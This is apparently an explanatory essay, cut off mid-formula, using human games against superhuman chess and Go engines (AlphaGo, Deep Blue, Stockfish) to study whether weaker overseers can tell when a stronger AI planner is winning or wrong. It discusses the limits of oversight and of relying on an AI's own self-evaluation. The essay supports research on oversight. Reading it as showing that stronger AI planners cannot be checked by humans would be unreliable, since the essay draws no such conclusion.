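# What human play against superhuman game engines shows about overseeing stronger strategists

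## The question, the engines and how their advantage is measured

Chess and Go are two-player board games in which both players see everything and chance plays no part, so the better planner usually wins. Computer programs now play both games far better than any person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and programs have improved a great deal since. A program that plays moves and scores positions is called an engine. An engine counts as superhuman if it beats the best humans in ordinary play.

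AI systems are taking on longer and more complicated tasks, and somebody has to judge their plans, correct them or stop them. This overseer may be a much weaker planner than the AI, so it matters whether people can tell, in time to act, that a much stronger agent is beating them. Games against engines bear on this question because humans have been in that position for decades, and there are move-by-move records of their games.

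"Knowing" can mean several things here, and a person may have one kind of knowledge without the others. The most basic is knowing who is winning, which a player can notice without understanding how it happened. Everybody knows this at the end of a game, so it matters how early the losing side notices and whether they can still do anything about it.

Judging a move or a piece of advice is a separate ability. The overseer must accept or refuse a single proposal, such as giving up a rook for an attack. Someone who knows the game is going badly may still be unable to tell which of two suggested moves would help.

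An overseer might also catch the stronger side's own mistakes. When the adviser is very good, judging its advice accurately doesn't show that an overseer can do this, because a person who accepts every suggestion from a superhuman engine will be right nearly every time and catch none of its errors.

Games can test all of this because researchers can check the players' judgements. When an overseer rejects a business plan, nobody learns how the plan would have gone. A chess game has a known result and an exact record, and a researcher can ask a player for a judgement without the engine's help, then compare it with the engine's. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a novice can now use an engine to learn at once whether a move was a blunder. For chess endings with very few pieces, researchers can replace the engine's estimate with a certain answer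 from a tablebase, a database of completely solved positions.

But an engine gives its verdict as a number, without reasons. Hebbar and colleagues note that elite grandmasters spend hours turning engine output into explanations and plans that a human can use. Language models cannot yet do this reliably. When the researchers had several models explain chess moves, 22% of GPT-5.4's checkable statements were false, and 9.2% were still false when it could consult an engine and other chess tools. No model covered more than about 58% of the ideas that human experts had marked as important.

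Oversight is in some ways easier in a board game, where the rules are fixed, the whole position is visible and the opponent's aim is known. None of this is guaranteed when an AI system works in a company. In other ways the game is harder, because a player has limited time and usually no help, while an overseer elsewhere may have time, colleagues and other software. Results from games therefore need some adjustment for these differences before they apply to oversight in general.

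### The two games

In chess each side starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that it cannot escape. Many games between strong players end in a draw. Players roughly count material in pawns, with a knight or bishop worth about three, a rook five and a queen nine. Engines also measure advantage in pawns, but express it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

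Go starts with an empty grid of 19 by 19 lines. The players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections, and the stones never move. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The side that controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives a few points for moving second. Material counts for much less than in chess, because a large group of stones may turn out to be doomed, and its survival can depend on fighting many moves away.

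### How an engine chooses a move

A modern engine combines an evaluation, which estimates who stands better in a position, with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. On White's turn, the engine goes through White's legal moves, Black's replies to each, White's answers to those, and so on down to some depth. It uses the evaluation to score the position at the end of each line. It then works backwards by a method called minimax, which assumes that White will always pick the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest.

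A complete search soon becomes impossible. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game and usually more later on. At 30 moves a turn, looking nine turns ahead (enough to find a forced checkmate in five) already means about 20 trillion lines. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine at or near the top of most rating lists, put the practical limit of a complete search at a depth of eight, perhaps ten. Stockfish goes much deeper by pruning, which means dropping branches that look poor. It returns to some of them later and follows other branches, such as checks to the king, further than the rest. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered on average only about 1.5 moves per turn. That is about 640 million positions, which a program can search in minutes at millions of positions a second.

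The engine's choice of move then depends on how it evaluates the position at the end of each line. Programmers used to write the evaluation by hand, adding points for a rook and subtracting them for an exposed king. Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of these handwritten rules, according to release notes carried by the chess server Lichess, and its evaluation now comes entirely from a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that training tunes on examples. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions already scored by a strong network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

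Leela follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself (self-play) and used no human games. Training starts with a network whose settings are random. The program plays a batch of games, using tree search to pick its moves. The training procedure then adjusts the network to bring its first guess at a good move closer to the move the search chose, and its evaluation closer to the actual result. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games to learn from. The cycle runs for millions of games.

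The leading Go engines work similarly. For any position, the network provides a shortlist of plausible moves and a win rate, which is its estimate of the probability that a given side will win. The search then spends most of its computation on moves that are high on the shortlist or have turned out well so far.

### What an Elo rating measures

Players and engines alike receive an Elo rating, after the statistician Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players, where a win counts one point and a draw half a point. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

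A's expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

After each event, a player's rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the points they scored and the points the formula predicted. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, so a 200-point difference should mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. It gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, and the notes for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) treat it as one "class unit" of skill.

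A human rated 2850 is 750 points below an engine rated 3600. Dividing 750 by 400 gives 1.875, and ten to that power is about 75, so the human's expected score is 1/76, or about 0.013 per game. Over a hundred games, that amounts to two or three draws and no wins. The gap is a little under four class units. On the Buffalo reckoning, four units also separate keen club players rated in the 1900s from players rated between 1000 and 1200.

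The figure of 0.013 is less reliable than it looks because the two ratings come from separate pools. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates humans on games against other humans. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026, at 2804. His 2882 in 2014 is the highest rating any human has reached. Engine ratings come from games between engines. The formula determines only the differences between ratings within a pool, so whoever runs a list has to anchor it by setting a reference rating, and different anchors give different ratings for the same program.

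*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the latest figures from a group of volunteer testers, whose lists rate Stockfish 18 widely differently. It has 4093 on the list for Fischer Random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order, and 3829 on a list that uses another set of altered starting positions. (An engine called Reckless is 8 points ahead of it on the Fischer Random list, which is within the margin of error.) According to the formula, Carlsen, rated 2804, should score one point in about 1,670 games against the first rating and one in about 370 against the second, though neither prediction deserves much trust.

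Engine testers disagree about this. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, observed that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 in blitz, a fast form of the game, and 3600 in slower games, and concluded that at least one figure had to be wrong. John Kominek, another tester, replied that the lists were "two unconnected pools of players", each internally consistent. Kominek had seen ratings drift in a 2023 experiment in which versions of Stockfish played mostly against copies of themselves once their computing budget passed a certain size. The older versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 on the resulting scale, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3600, although version 15.1 would have easily beaten version 10 in a direct match at equal budgets.

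Matches against people would settle how large the gap is, but the gap makes this difficult because, as the Stockfish developers point out, a human would have to play long enough to collect at least a handful of wins and draws. The Elo formula may also be too harsh on the weaker side. Kominek reports that in human games between players far apart in rating, the stronger one scores less than Elo predicts. Thinking time offers a comparison that doesn't depend on rating lists. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be an even match for the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. The estimate did not come from a match, and later versions are much stronger. A rating of 3600 is best read as a conventional label for a very large advantage whose exact size nobody has measured.

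### From centipawns to win rates

Ratings describe players. To say who is winning a particular game, and how bad a particular move was, researchers need the engine's evaluation of positions, and centipawns are an awkward unit for it. Lichess converts an evaluation of c centipawns into a win rate with the formula

win rate (%) = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1).

A level position gives a win rate of 50%. For an advantage of 100 centipawns, e^(−0.368) is about 0.692, the fraction 2/1.692 is 1.182, and the win rate is about 59%. An advantage of 300 centipawns, roughly an extra knight, gives about 75%. The curve has the same S-shape as the Elo formula, and if the two are matched, an extra pawn on this scale is worth about 64 rating points.

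The conversion also gives a sensible measure of mistakes: the drop in win rate from before a move to after it. A player who loses 300 centipawns in a level position falls from 50% to 25%, but the same loss from +900 to +600 lowers the win rate only from about 96% to 90%. No move can gain anything by this measure, because a position where a strong move is available already counts as good. Lichess adds that the engine can assess whether a move was sound but not how hard it was to find, which matters when judging a human's play.

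Lichess fitted the curve to human games, with players rated about 2300 as its benchmark. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) used the same formula to analyse an experiment in *Turing Tests in Chess*. They caution that it leaves out the probability of a draw, and that for weaker players the result shows how favourable a position is and should not be taken literally as a chance of winning. Engines need a different conversion. Since version 15.1, the Stockfish developers have scaled their evaluation so that +100 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine. If nearly all the other games end in draws, the expected score is close to 75%, compared with the 59% that Lichess gives for the same number. Other programs use their own scales. According to the University at Buffalo notes, changing an engine's scores does not affect its play as long as the moves stay in the same order.

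Both conversions assume equally strong opponents, which a human and a superhuman engine are not. A club player who is 100 centipawns ahead of Stockfish has the better position but will almost certainly lose. In such a game, "who is winning" can mean either who has the better position or who will win, and the answers may differ for most of the game. A player can correctly predict the likely result from the opponent's reputation alone.

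### Strength on average and strength in every position

An Elo rating is an average over the games an engine plays, so it contains almost no information about positions that seldom come up. If an engine had a blind spot that ordinary play reached once in a hundred thousand games, the effect on its rating would be far too small to detect. Yet an opponent who had found the blind spot and could steer towards it might win repeatedly.

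Stockfish has won championships despite documented weaknesses of this general kind. Its search discards more than 90% of the available moves, so it sometimes overlooks a short forced checkmate until it has searched very deep. Plain minimax, a far weaker way to play chess, would find the same mate much sooner. Discarding moves lets Stockfish search deeper, which improves its results over thousands of games. Until version 19, it also used a second, smaller network alongside the main one. The Stockfish team says that removing it improved play in positions where the small network had underperformed.

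Self-play can leave similar gaps. A network that trains on its own games gets much more practice in the positions those games reach than in positions neither side would choose to enter. KataGo, a leading Go engine, is superhuman against ordinary opposition but has flaws that amateurs can learn to exploit.

So a stronger planner does make mistakes that an overseer could try to catch, but they are hard to find. The Stockfish developers know about the missed checkmates because they can compare one search with another. A person at the board would have to find the mate unaided, in a position where a program that examines millions of positions a second has just missed it.

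## What professionals believed while they were losing to AlphaGo and Deep Blue

Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, played AlphaGo five times in Seoul in March 2016 and lost four of the games. He had predicted that he would win 5-0, or maybe 4-1, according to NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). Other professionals had studied AlphaGo's earlier games and, according to the University of Toronto, gave it a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game. So at the start of the match, Lee could tell that he was losing only from the board, not from AlphaGo's reputation.

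DeepMind's staff could follow AlphaGo's win rate during play. The company released part of that record in September 2016, when it published commentaries by Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, with analysis by two stronger players, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The commentaries include AlphaGo's assessments from the time of play (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*). Fan also watched Lee during the games and wrote down his sighs and expressions. This evidence has obvious weaknesses, since Fan was guessing at Lee's thoughts from his face and writing for the winning side, and the win rates come from the engine's maker. But the commentaries show a player's mood alongside the engine's estimate at the same moves, which the live broadcasts could not do.

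### Game 5, move by move

Lee had won the fourth game and came to the fifth looking relaxed and confident, according to *Game 5* (Fan, 2016). He played Black, so he made the odd-numbered moves and AlphaGo the even-numbered ones.

| Move | AlphaGo's win rate | Lee, as Fan describes him |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | Has already sighed once; his hands shake a few moves later |
| 58 | Barely changed by the move | Grim beforehand, suddenly hopeful afterwards |
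| 68 | Above 70% | Pleased with his gains |
| 80 | 76% | Has just turned back to safety |
| 90 | 84% | Has seen that he is in trouble |
| 106 | 86% | Has 29 minutes left; AlphaGo has 57 |
| 144 | 92% | Trying everything to get back into the game |
| 280 | | Resigns, looking "utterly helpless" |

Just before move 58, the players were fighting over a group of AlphaGo's white stones, and if the group escaped, the game would be over. Many live commentators had already found a continuation that was bad for Lee, who was playing Black. Then AlphaGo exchanged move 58 for Lee's reply at 59, and its group died. This looked like a blunder to anyone watching, but when Fan went through the data afterwards, he found almost no change in the win rate.

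At move 60 AlphaGo started a sequence at the bottom of the board that Lee could have refuted earlier. The refutation no longer worked because the position had changed around the stones he had captured, and if he had tried it, AlphaGo could have brought them back to life. By move 68 AlphaGo had taken a large profit at the bottom and built a wall of stones facing the centre, while Lee was still enjoying his capture.

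Fan calls move 58 foolish by the standard of the best move, and he thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game. The commentators were probably right that it was a mistake, but they overestimated how much it mattered. An engine's win rate can also stay level after an apparent blunder because the engine has misjudged the fight, as happened in game 4 two days earlier. Fan says AlphaGo did not misjudge the fight here, and the rest of the game supports him, since White's lead kept growing.

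Lee's good mood seems to have affected his play. At move 79 he had to choose between running into the centre with a weak group and making it safe. Fan thinks that Lee would have run nine times out of ten, and that he held back mainly because he believed he was ahead, which would have been a good reason to avoid risk. Running was the better move in AlphaGo's analysis, and would have left the result uncertain. After AlphaGo replied at move 80, the centre and left became its territory, and Lee "suddenly realized his plight".

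By Fan's account, Lee noticed that he was behind somewhere between moves 80 and 85, but AlphaGo's win rate had passed 70% by move 68. He noticed at least 12 moves later than the engine, or about six of his own turns, in a game of 280 moves. The delay was short, but the move that Fan thinks Lee regretted most from the entire match came during it. Saying that the delay lost him the game would overstate its effect, because the win rate was above 70% before he turned back and 76% just afterwards, so AlphaGo already had most of its lead.

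He never caught up after he noticed the problem, though he played on for about 200 more moves. He had used up his main thinking time by move 150.

Observers who did not have the win rate described the game differently. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) describes Lee as "still struggling albeit a little ahead" in the middle game, followed by a struggle that went back and forth. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the top rank (9 dan) who commentated on the match in English, found it hard to say when AlphaGo was ahead or behind. He is quoted in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the game-by-game log that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, kept on Google's blog. The final margin was small, about two and a half points by the British Go Association's count.

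For most of the game, AlphaGo's estimated win rate pointed to the eventual winner, while the commentators kept changing their minds. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that its estimates were accurate, though. A side with a true 76% chance of winning loses about one game in four, so checking such an estimate takes many games, and the match had five.

### Who knew in the first three games

The contrast between people who could see the win rate and people who couldn't was sharpest in game 1. Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, watched it in a private room with Hassabis and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers. In *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, Chouard (2016) recounts that the technical team was sending AlphaGo's evaluation to Hassabis's phone. About three hours in, Hassabis passed the phone round to Google executives, who smiled. The public commentators remained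 unsure almost until the end. Redmond was still calling the game "very close" while Hassabis frowned and shook his head. Lee then resigned, three and a half hours after the start.

The Korea Times (2016) reported that game 1 appeared to turn in Lee's favour when AlphaGo made "inexplicable mistakes" that puzzled commentators. Afterwards, Lee said he had never imagined he would lose, according to the American Go E-Journal. He also blamed the defeat on an early mistake of his own. But after two more losses, he told reporters that he could not win game 1 even if he replayed it.

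In game 2 the commentators again could not tell who was ahead. The British Go Association's report calls it "a very even game all the way through" but also reports that Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned, a heavy defeat in professional Go. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that Hassabis said AlphaGo had been confident of victory from about the midpoint.

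But DeepMind's staff did not fully trust AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning. Hassabis told the press conference that the team "weren't that confident towards the end", because the professionals kept changing their minds about who was winning while the estimate continued to rise. Discounting the estimate because human experts disagreed was reasonable after only one previous game against Lee, but in this case it made the staff's judgement worse, because the estimate was the better source of information.

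Lee judged his position better than the commentators did. He said after game 2 that he had never felt he was leading. That doesn't mean he knew he was losing, and having just resigned, he may have remembered his doubts better than his hopes. He had also lost the day before, so he may have been more pessimistic from the start.

Game 3 is the only one of the three in which a human's judgment of when the game was lost matched the engine's. Andy Jackson, vice-president of the American Go Association, told Chouard that Lee had lost by move 35 of 176. A passing DeepMind scientist said that AlphaGo's evaluation matched Jackson's. But Jackson said this after the game, and the losing moment is much easier to pick out once the result is known.

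### Why the usual signals misled them

Go players judge who is ahead largely by estimating how much territory each side will end up with and comparing the totals. This works well when both players are trying to gain territory, but AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin.

Suppose late in a game AlphaGo can choose between two moves. The first wins by 15 points in 90 of every 100 continuations and loses in the remaining ten. The second wins by half a point in 97 of every 100. AlphaGo plays the second. An opponent counting territory sees a deficit of 15 points shrink to half a point and may think he is catching up, although his chance of winning has dropped from 10% to 3%.

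Something like this probably happened in May 2017, when a newer version of AlphaGo, Master, played a three-game match in Wuzhen against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes Hassabis's explanation that AlphaGo always takes "what it thinks is the most certain path to victory". The article also points out that nobody had seen this in the match against Lee because all five games ended in resignation, before anyone counted the score.

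Not everyone took the small margin to mean a close game. *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* (Garlock, 2017) reports that Redmond had AlphaGo ahead from fairly early in the game, and the Go programmer Anders Kierulf tweeted that Ke never seemed to have a real chance. In Uberdude's forum thread *AlphaGo vs Ke Jie Game discussion*, a user who had followed a Japanese broadcast reported that another engine, DeepZenGo, favoured AlphaGo from the beginning, with a win rate above 80% in the middle of the game and close to 100% by the end. Redmond had called game 1 against Lee very close a year earlier, so he may have learned in the meantime how AlphaGo plays when it is ahead. The Ke game may also just have been easier to read, since Uberdude describes it as fairly peaceful, while the first game against Lee was full of fighting.

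Strange moves were the other misleading signal. When a strong human plays a move that looks bad, it usually is bad. AlphaGo played move 37 of game 2 on the fifth line from the edge, in a large empty area, where professionals would not normally play. Announcers and many of the players in the room thought it was a mistake, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). A poster in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had seen comments about a move that made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh, and wondered if it was this one. Based on its data, DeepMind put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, in a statement reproduced by History of Information. Later reports of the match called it the turning point.

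The commentators also had trouble saying what Lee had done wrong. The same forum poster tuned in around move 150 of game 2 and heard a 9-dan professional, Kim Myungwan, say that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting one particular fight. AlphaGo's win rate had been rising since the midpoint. If Lee was losing ground without making any move that a top professional would criticise, then some of the moves that professionals considered normal were weakening his position. Another 9-dan, Yoo Changhyuk, blamed the defeat on errors that Lee made in overtime, near the end. These may have been real errors, but AlphaGo had already been ahead for a long time.

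The professional Younggil An called AlphaGo's move 80 in game 1 "slack". In a blog post from the same day, *Four More Games* (2016), Kierulf wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing the last risk in that area. Human professionals also play safe when they are ahead, so a slack move can support a suspicion that the opponent is winning, but anyone who thinks the game is close will take it for a wasted turn. Jackson suspected that such odd moves led Lee to underestimate AlphaGo at the start of the match.

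Human opponents reveal things through their behavior that AlphaGo did not. Fan thinks that a person would have needed immense courage to play White's attack at moves 76 and 78 of game 5, because White would have been in deep trouble if it failed. A human would have hesitated, and Lee might have learned something from the hesitation, but AlphaGo took about the same time over most of its moves. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones, sat across from Lee, and some professionals reportedly found his body language misleading. One poster in emeraldemon's thread passed on their complaint that in game 1 he smacked down a stone with evident excitement on a move that they thought poor.

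### Ke Jie's second game

By the middle of his second game against AlphaGo, Ke Jie thought he was very close to winning, and he pressed a hand to his chest to calm his heart. He lost after 155 moves, but engine evaluations largely support his midgame judgment, unlike Lee's in game 5.

AlphaGo evaluated Ke's first 50 moves as virtually perfect, and the game was close for the first hundred. Silver said in DeepMind's (2017) press release that AlphaGo had rated the position as balanced, with Ke slightly better out of the opening if anything, and had predicted its own win only towards the end. DeepZenGo's figures, which came from outside DeepMind, were similar. According to the user in Uberdude's thread, it gave Ke a win rate of up to 60% early on and began to favour AlphaGo only after about move 100. Ke was White, so part of that 60% may reflect the points that White receives for moving second.

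His judgement of the position was therefore good, if a little generous. His claim to be "very close to winning" was less sound, because a level position gave him much less chance of winning against an opponent this strong. AlphaGo, playing under a pseudonym, had already beaten him in online games. He had given himself little chance before the match, and that estimate was probably a better guide to the result than the position at move 80.

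The decisive fight was a ko, a position where the players could keep capturing the same stone back and forth forever. The rules forbid recapturing at once, so a player must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Whoever runs out of threats first loses the ko. Another professional, Shi Yue, went over the game with Ke afterwards and explained the miscalculation in an interview that a user relayed to the thread. Ke expected AlphaGo to make its threat at a particular point at move 133, but AlphaGo played the point next to it. This left Ke one threat short, and he was visibly frustrated.

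That was some 30 moves after DeepZenGo's estimate had turned. The comparison is rough because, according to Kazinform's *Human mistake costs Ke's chance at overtaking AlphaGo*, the AlphaGo team did not share how AlphaGo's own win rate changed during the game. Ke blamed his nerves. "Maybe because I was too excited I made some stupid moves," he told reporters, according to the American Go E-Journal. Ke thought his hope had made him play worse, and Lee's complacency appeared to have done the same to him, though the two had different causes.

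### The game that AlphaGo misjudged

In most of these games, the people who could see AlphaGo's win rate knew more than those who could not. But Game 4 against Lee shows the danger of an overseer relying only on the stronger planner's own assessment of how things are going.

AlphaGo was Black and held a strong position in the first half. At move 78 Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2. AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a serious mistake. Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87. For those eight moves, the estimate showed a comfortable lead in a game AlphaGo was probably already losing. AlphaGo then lost more points with some odd moves and resigned after move 180.

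The delay arises because AlphaGo's moves and its estimated win rate come from the same networks and the same search. If their evaluation of a fight is wrong, AlphaGo plays the wrong move, and its estimated win rate stays too high until the consequences are near enough for the search to find. More thinking time would probably not have helped at move 79. One user in the forum thread Solomon, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, cites a chart of thinking times, according to which AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on the move. The same user argues that the refutation lay too deep, given that the evaluation took another eight moves to fall.

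It's less clear that the humans caught the mistake. They admired move 78, and the game log quotes Redmond calling it "really brilliant". But *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that when Redmond analysed the game that night and the next day, he became convinced that the move did not work because AlphaGo could have answered it. Solomon, a strong amateur, found a better reply one point away from the one AlphaGo chose, and noted that Gu Li and Ke Jie had both discussed the move on their broadcasts without considering this reply. According to another poster, Younggil An said that he had not seen it while watching.

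Many experts who saw that Lee had turned the game round had the wrong explanation for it. They credited him with a winning move, when he had played a good practical try that AlphaGo failed to refute. An observer who doesn't see the refutation can't notice that AlphaGo missed it. Lee may not have seen it either, but he didn't need to, because he played the best move he could find and AlphaGo answered it wrongly.

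A different engine does much better here. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) ran the game through KataGo, which still rated Black comfortably ahead after move 78. KataGo learned from other games and would have given an independent warning at move 79, had it existed in 2016. DeepMind had no such independent check. Its programmers told reporters that they were not good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses, and said in a statement after the game, carried by beSUCCESS, that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". They were still reviewing the position with Redmond at breakfast the next day.

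### Kasparov resigns a position that may have been drawn

Lee overestimated his position in game 5. Garry Kasparov may have underestimated his in the second game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue. He resigned after Deep Blue moved its rook to a6 on move 45, but within two days analysts were saying that he could have drawn.

The idea was to move the black queen to e3, giving up a bishop. White's extra piece would not matter if Black could then check the white king endlessly, because the game would be a draw. It was hard to see that this worked. The Independent's *Chess* column, written during the match, describes how one computer found a pawn move for White that seemed to stop the checks. Further analysis then found a quiet pawn move for Black that made one extra check possible at the end of a long variation. During game 3, C. J. Tan of the Deep Blue team came on stage and announced that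 the team had given the queen move to the machine, which had assessed the position as a draw after several minutes of calculation.

If that is correct, Deep Blue and Kasparov were both wrong about the position, or at least neither found the draw in time. Deep Blue had either lost a winning position or never had one, and Kasparov did not notice. He lost the match by 3½ to 2½, so a draw in game 2 would have tied it if the other results had stayed the same.

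Later analysts have not all accepted the draw. In *Did Kasparov resign too early vs Deep Blue*, a discussion on Chess.com, one user gives a line of about twenty moves that ends in a known drawn endgame. Another, samholland, had Stockfish 5 play Black against Houdini 4. The engines drew with half an hour each, but White won with an hour each. Two games between different engines are not enough to show whether the position is a draw, and White may have won only because Stockfish made a mistake. A poster in the TalkChess thread *Deep Blue* argues that White can improve with a queen move on move 48 and keep practical winning chances, but does not claim a forced win.

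Engines have given conflicting evaluations of endings that can arise from the game. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, also on TalkChess, Lyudmil Tsvetkov maintained that White was winning in all lines and reported that Stockfish put White 700 centipawns ahead in one of them. His opponent replied that Komodo, Houdini and Stockfish all gave 0.00, an even position. On the Lichess scale, those scores correspond to win rates of about 93% and 50%. The position in which Kasparov resigned has far too many pieces for a tablebase to decide it. The evidence supports little more than the description in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, which calls the position "possibly drawn".

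Why Kasparov gave up is harder to establish. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an eyewitness report by computer scientists, describes a tendency among commentators, spectators and journalists to praise Kasparov's play and find fault with Deep Blue's, so the atmosphere around the match did not encourage excessive respect for the machine. Kasparov may have felt differently at the board. A player who assumes that his opponent has calculated everything will be too sure that a bad-looking position is lost, and will have little reason to keep looking for a way out. Even without that assumption, Kasparov would have had to find the queen move and the quiet pawn move behind it on his own, with his clock running, and Deep Blue needed several minutes to confirm the draw even after somebody had suggested the first move.

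## How accurately players judge positions and their own strength

Fan Hui had to infer Lee Sedol's beliefs from his face, and Ke Jie described what he had believed only after he had lost. Psychologists can get better evidence by showing players a position, asking which side is better and comparing their answers with an engine's. Players can't base their answers on an opponent's reputation because the test has no opponent, and players of different strengths can judge the same positions.

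### Judging a position in five seconds

*Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) tested 63 players. The weakest were candidate masters, who are already strong by club standards. Eight were rated above 2700, at a time when only 39 players in the world had reached that level. The participants saw 56 positions for five seconds each. After each one, the screen went blank and they chose one of seven answers, from "Black has a decisive advantage" through "equal" to "White has a decisive advantage". The positions came from recent games between professionals rated about 2600, which the participants were unlikely to know. The researchers took the correct answers from the engine Fritz 12 and counted how many steps each player's answer was from the engine's.

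| Group | Rating | Players | Average error (steps) | Improvement on always answering "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2000–2199 | 14 | 1.58 | 8% |
| Masters | 2200–2399 | 15 | 1.52 | 11% |
| International players | 2400–2599 | 17 | 1.39 | 19% |
| World-class players | 2600 and above | 17 | 1.17 | 32% |

The last column compares the players with someone who never looks at the board. The researchers chose eight positions for each of the seven answers. A person who always said "equal" would therefore be right on one seventh of the positions and off by one, two and three steps on two sevenths each, an average error of 12/7, or about 1.71 steps. Answering at random would give an average error of 16/7, or about 2.29. The candidate masters did only slightly better than a person who said "equal" every time.

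The average error gives indirect evidence of how often players picked the wrong side. A player who recognised every level position and always knew which side was better could have an average error of at most 10/7, or about 1.43. That would mean judging the size of every advantage as badly as possible, two steps off on small advantages, one on clear advantages and two on decisive ones. Candidate masters and masters had larger average errors, so they must sometimes have named the wrong side or confused a level position with an unequal one. They probably did so fairly often, since few people misjudge size as badly as possible every time.

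Chassy and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the results:

average error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × Elo rating.

Each extra 100 rating points reduces the error by about 0.07 of a step. If this linear trend continues to ratings just below those of the weakest players in the sample, the error reaches 1.71 steps at about 1990. An ordinary club player who glances at a position for five seconds would then do no better than someone who says "equal" without looking. If the trend continues to higher ratings, the error reaches zero at 4366. Nobody has checked that the trend stays linear at either end.

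Players made larger errors in complex positions (about 25 pieces on the board) than in simple ones (about 16), averaging 1.50 steps against 1.31. They also made larger errors when one side was far ahead, which is worrying for oversight because a large disadvantage is what an overseer most needs to notice. The researchers suggest that strong players see few very lopsided positions and so learn less about them. The scale probably explains part of the effect, since an answer can be six steps off when White is winning decisively but at most three when the position is equal, and an unsure player will sensibly choose something near the middle. The researchers also excluded positions where checkmate was near, which would have been the easiest lopsided ones to judge.

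Some of the measured error may come from mistakes by Fritz 12, which is much weaker than today's engines. The boundaries between labels are also conventions, so a player who calls an advantage "small" when the engine's score puts it just inside "clear" is off by one step but may understand the position perfectly well. Hebbar and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored comments on chess moves. They note that human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about borderline moves, often for good practical reasons, and that scoring those cases would measure agreement with a cutoff.

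Most overseers would have longer than the five seconds allowed in the 2023 experiment. Two older experiments, which Chassy and colleagues describe briefly, gave players more time. Holding (1979) gave them three minutes to evaluate a position, and Charness (1981) gave them ten seconds for endgames. Better players gave better evaluations in both, but even the best were rated below 2000, lower than anyone in the 2023 sample. The three experiments can't show how much a person gains by thinking for longer, because they used different players and positions.

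Experiments on choosing moves suggest that extra time would probably have reduced the errors in the 2023 experiment, especially in the complex positions. In a 2012 study by Moxley and others, players at every level tended to improve on their first idea in complex positions when they had five minutes to think. But in a 1988 study by Calderwood and others, cited by Chassy and colleagues, masters played about as well at five seconds a move as at two minutes, while players rated 1600 to 1800 got worse when hurried. Time alone does not solve the problem, since Lee Sedol had two hours on his clock in game 5 and still thought he was ahead when he wasn't.

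### How much depends on the position

A test with 56 positions is too small to show which kinds of position people get wrong. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. They kept only positions with six or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, because tablebases show with certainty whether each one is a win, a draw or a loss. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

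The researchers measured difficulty by what they call blunder potential, the share of the legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 18 of them throw away the win, the blunder potential is 0.9, and a person choosing at random would blunder 90% of the time. Real players do much better. Their blunder rate roughly follows the formula

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β),

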